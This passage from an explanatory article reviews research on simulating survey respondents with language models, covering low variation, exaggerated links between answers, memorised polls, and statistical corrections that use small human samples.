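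In a real survey, the results for smaller groups have to add up to the result for the larger one, because they come from the same people. When a model answers separately for each group, its results may not add up this way. Post-stratification combines the results for many small groups, so the total can then depend on how finely the researcher divided the population.

Posts could ease this problem more than any of the others. Dana's posts about the short-staffed ward and the $240 rent increase describe experiences that a model can't infer from Dana's age and sex. In the study by Park and colleagues, interviews and survey answers made Claude's simulations more like the person and less like a generic respondent. But posts help only on subjects that a person writes about, and the model still has to put each person in the right group, which is hard for traits such as income.

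### Too little variation

Before Pew found nearly universal answers, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar lack of variation. In that study, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo rated social and political groups while answering as personas with demographic and political characteristics, and its answers varied less than those in the real survey. Li, Li and Qiu also found that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 underrepresented minority opinions.

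Low variation makes a simulated survey look more precise than it is. If 950 of 1,000 simulated respondents agree with a statement, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 1.4 points. But if 70% of the public actually agrees, the result is off by 25 points. Simulating more people doesn't help. When Verasight raised the number of THESEUS's simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

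Simulated averages can be useful even when the variation around them is wrong. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared simulated answers with the European Social Survey. It concludes that simulations may help rank countries roughly on topics where an outside check has already shown that they work and no survey data from similar countries exists. It advises against using them to predict individuals or to study differences within a country.

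Researchers can increase the variation in the simulated answers by changing the prompt, but this can make individual predictions worse. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested six prompts and three models on two General Social Survey questions with 340 respondents. Prompts that predicted more individuals' answers correctly could give less accurate estimates of the share of people choosing each answer. The test was small, but the result makes sense because choosing the most likely answer for each person exaggerates the majority.

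Posts might add some real variation, since two nurses of the same age can post very different things. They won't add much for people who rarely post or on subjects that few people mention.

### False links between answers

Surveys also help researchers find out which opinions go together, and stereotyping can make these links look much stronger than they are. Suppose half the population are Democrats and half are Republicans. 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans favor each of two policies, and within each party, people's views on the two policies are unrelated.

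| | Democrats in favor of each policy | Republicans in favor of each policy | Overall support | Correlation between the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.16 |
| Exaggerated party differences | 85% | 15% | 50% | 0.49 |
| Everyone follows their party | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1 |

All three rows have the same overall support, so comparing the totals would show no error. But a researcher using the simulated answers would conclude that almost everyone who supports the first policy also supports the second.

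Links can also be too weak, as they were for Rahimzadeh and colleagues' Bluesky personas. Basing those personas on real posts instead of invented stories barely strengthened the links. This discouraging result is the most direct evidence on whether posts fix the problem, although small models wrote the answers.

Bisbee and colleagues found such errors in regressions, which estimate how much an answer changes with one trait, such as age, when other traits stay the same. The estimates from ChatGPT's answers often differed from those from the real survey, even though the average answers were close.

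In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) found that language models' survey answers fit together differently from people's. They gave 28 models demographic personas and compared their answers to 52 attitude questions with the 2024 General Social Survey. One measure was how much of the variation in all the answers a single underlying scale could explain. This would range from about 2% (1/52) if the opinions were unrelated to 100% if everyone's opinions followed from their position between left and right.

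#### The right shares, the wrong people

Kumagae and Kaneko tested whether correcting the share of respondents giving each answer also corrects how answers to different questions combine. They had six language models, including GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answer 100 questions from each of two American surveys. Each prompt included a persona with up to eight characteristics, along with up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers.

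They then treated each person's 100 answers as a point and measured how far every real respondent was from the nearest simulated one. They took the distance within which 95% of real respondents had a simulated match and divided it by the same distance measured between real people. A score of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another human sample would, and higher scores mean some real people have no close match.

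| Source of the answers | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another group of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model that reproduces shares and pairwise links | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Language models after correcting the shares | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

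In the third row, a computer draws each answer at random, in proportion to how often the real group gave it. The resulting simulated people have no consistent views, yet they covered the real population better than any of the language models in the main test. Kumagae and Kaneko then adjusted the language models' answers so that the shares for each question matched the human ones. This helped, but the scores remained above those of the statistical model in the second row. The statistical models were fitted to the same people they were tested on, so a fairer test would narrow the gap somewhat.

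The language models failed in two ways. Some, such as Llama 3.3 70B, produced only respondents close to typical people and left out unusual ones. Others, such as GPT-5.4-nano, produced combinations of answers on the election survey that were unusually far from any real person's. Larger models and longer answer histories mostly helped, but none of the language models did as well as the statistical model.

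Simulating more people is not a practical solution either. Extrapolating roughly from a test with 10,000 simulated respondents, the researchers estimated that three of the open models would need at least 500,000 to cover a group of 100 real people as well as another 100 real people would.

Posts might help here by showing where a person differs from their group. If a Republican argues for stricter gun laws on Bluesky, a model can use that post to avoid predicting the typical Republican answer on guns. But the post shows only one exception, and the model will probably still fill in the other 99 answers from the usual pattern.

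### Remembered polls

A model can estimate the president's approval rating without any information about the people it simulates, because its training data contains hundreds of polls on the subject. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on which party people planned to vote for in the congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points.

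This is consistent with the model having memorized published results, but doesn't prove it. People's views of a president are more stable, and more closely tied to party, than their views on a subject they have barely heard of, so a model that hadn't memorized any polls might show the same pattern. A better test is to ask a question whose answer has changed since the model's training ended. The simulated midterm polls in effect did this, and Verasight's version leaned toward the party that had won two years earlier.

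Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. An election forecaster doesn't need to talk to anyone, because the votes will show whether the forecast was right, but a measurement of what people think today has no such check. A model that has memorized old polls can forecast decently when opinion changes slowly, but it can't detect a change it has no information about.

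Recent posts could in principle address this problem by supplying new information, but in practice that hasn't been enough. Giving simulated respondents live news did not improve Verasight's results, and PoSSUM, which used recent posts on X, detected less than half of the swing between 2020 and 2024. Even with news and posts, a model still has to infer how people who aren't posting have reacted.

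### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

The main reply to these audits is that researchers don't have to use a simulation as it comes. They can ask a small random sample of real people the same question, simulate those people too, and use the difference to correct the full simulation. Researchers call this rectification:

corrected result = simulated average for everyone + average (human answer − simulated answer) among the people who did both

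Suppose a simulation of a large population estimates that 62% support a policy. Among 400 people whom the researcher also interviewed, the simulation estimates 60% support, but only 50% said they supported it. The simulation is 10 points too high for this group, so the corrected estimate for the population is 62 + (50 − 60) = 52%.

The correction removes the bias however bad the simulation is, because the 400 are a random sample of the population being simulated, so their average error should be about the same as everyone's. If the model's estimates had been 30 points too high everywhere, at 82% overall and 80% among the 400, the corrected result would still be 52%.

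The same formula can be written another way, which makes it clearer what the simulation contributes:

corrected result = human average + (simulated average for everyone − simulated average for the people interviewed) = 50 + (62 − 60) = 52%

The estimate is based on the human answers, and the simulation only adjusts for chance differences between the people interviewed and the whole population. The simulated answers for the 400 interviewed people are 2 points less favorable than those for the whole population, so the researcher raises the human result by 2 points.

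#### How many interviews it saves

Whether to trust that adjustment depends on how well the simulation distinguishes the people who are in favor from those who aren't. If it can't, the 2 points are noise. The solution is to multiply the adjustment by a weight between 0 and 1. The best weight is *r*/*s*, where *r* is again the correlation across people and *s* the relative spread of the simulated answers. (If this comes out above 1, because the simulated answers vary very little, the weight should be above 1 too.)

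The weight can determine whether the simulation helps at all. In the 19 twin studies, *r* was about 0.21 and *s* was typically 0.63, so the best weight is about one-third, and the corrected result in the example becomes 50.7%. With the full adjustment, the error variance would be 1.13 times that of the interviews alone, the same ratio as between the twins' error and that of the average answer. The 400 interviews would then give only as much precision as 353 interviews without the simulation, so the researcher would do better to ignore it.

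With the best weight and a very large number of simulated answers, *n* interviews are worth

*n* / (1 − *r*²)

| Correlation across people | What 400 interviews are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 417 |
| 0.5 | 533 |
| 0.7 | 784 |
| 0.9 | 2,105 |

At the correlation of about 0.2 that digital twins reached in new studies, the simulation saves 17 interviews out of 417. Kinzinger and Hartmann's best correlation, 0.59, would save about 214 out of 614, but they had hundreds of answers from each person to questions in the same survey. Halving the number of interviews requires a correlation of about 0.71.

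The formula can also measure the value of personal information in interviews. In the twin studies, hundreds of earlier answers raised the average correlation from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.197. This raises the value of 400 interviews from about 409 interviews to 416, so the earlier answers were worth about seven interviews for this purpose.

A high share of correct answers doesn't guarantee that twins will reduce the number of interviews needed. The twins in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (September 2026) got 71.7% of answers right, but the formula for the reduction doesn't include accuracy. Giving everyone the most common answer can be just as accurate, and it replaces no interviews. To tell whether twins can replace some interviews, a researcher needs the correlation between the twins' answers and people's real answers to the specific question.

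Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested the approach in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, using two panel surveys with questions on nutrition, politics and economics. Simulated answers alone had a bias of 24% to 86%. Correcting them with human answers reduced the bias to below 5% and increased the effective sample size by up to 14%. By the formula above, a 14% gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 and would make 400 interviews as precise as 456.

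They also looked at how to divide a fixed number of human answers between training the model and correcting it. They argue against the usual practice of using all the answers for training. Training can make the predictions better, but without separate human answers, the researcher can't tell how much bias is left.

So the correction works, mainly because of the human answers. This makes it a good response to concerns about bias in simulations, but a weak argument for replacing surveys with them. The savings are modest unless the model predicts individuals well, which has been the hardest task for simulations. There is also little evidence so far on whether the final conclusions are reliable. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* lists seven studies on estimating quantities such as averages and treatment effects, and only two on whether statistical inferences from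 simulated data are valid.

#### Correcting the results for groups

A correction that fixes the estimate for the whole population can still leave the estimates for groups within it wrong. Suppose a simulation's estimate is 20 points too high for Republicans and exactly right for Democrats, and the two groups are the same size. The average error is 10 points, so the correction subtracts 10 points from everyone. The overall estimate is now right, but the estimate for Republicans is still 10 points too high and the one for Democrats is now 10 points too low.

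The researcher could calculate a separate correction for each group, but only with enough interviews in each. A random sample of 400 American adults contains about 50 Black adults, and a result from 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points. The groups that are simulated least accurately often have too few interviews to calculate a reliable correction.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* offers a partial solution for researchers who already have a real survey result for the whole population. A model's errors for a group tend to resemble its errors for the whole population (the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.89), so the method adds the model's estimate of the gap between the two to the real result. For example, if a model estimates that 62% of the public and 75% of young people are in favor, the gap is 13 points. If a real survey finds that 50% of the public is in favor,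 the corrected estimate for young people is 50 + 13 = 63%.

This simple step made the simulations worth 1.9 to 4.9 times as many respondents. For Claude Fable 5.2, it raised the value from 27 members of a group to 116, and putting the real overall result in the prompt raised it to 163. All eleven models then did better than using the overall result for every group.

These are probably the most promising results for simulated surveys. In a survey of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 5% of the population has about 50 respondents, so an estimate as accurate as one from 163 respondents would be better than the survey's own figure for the group. The survey would still be better for women, since it would have about 500 female respondents. The method also needs a new human result for every question, and it assumes that the model is wrong in about the same way for the group as for everyone else.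 Pew's larger errors for Republicans and Black adults suggest that this assumption can fail for some of the groups researchers most want to study.

#### Correcting a simulation based on posts

None of these corrections has an obvious way to include people who don't post. The corrections need people who have both answered the survey and been simulated, and people can be simulated from posts only if they have an account, share it with the researcher and have written something. If they are all active users of X, the corrected result will at best describe active users of X, and reweighting can't be relied on to fix that.

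Finding enough of these people through an ordinary survey is also expensive. In the survey used by Joseph and colleagues, about 73 of every 1,000 respondents gave a Twitter handle and had ever tweeted. At that rate, a researcher who wants 400 people with both posts and survey answers has to survey about 5,500. Those 5,500 answers alone would give a far more precise estimate of public opinion than 400 interviews combined with any number of simulated users.

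A researcher could save money by contacting account holders directly and surveying only them. But those who reply may differ from those who don't. If those who reply also state their views most openly in their posts, the simulation will be more accurate for them than for everyone else, and the correction will be too small.
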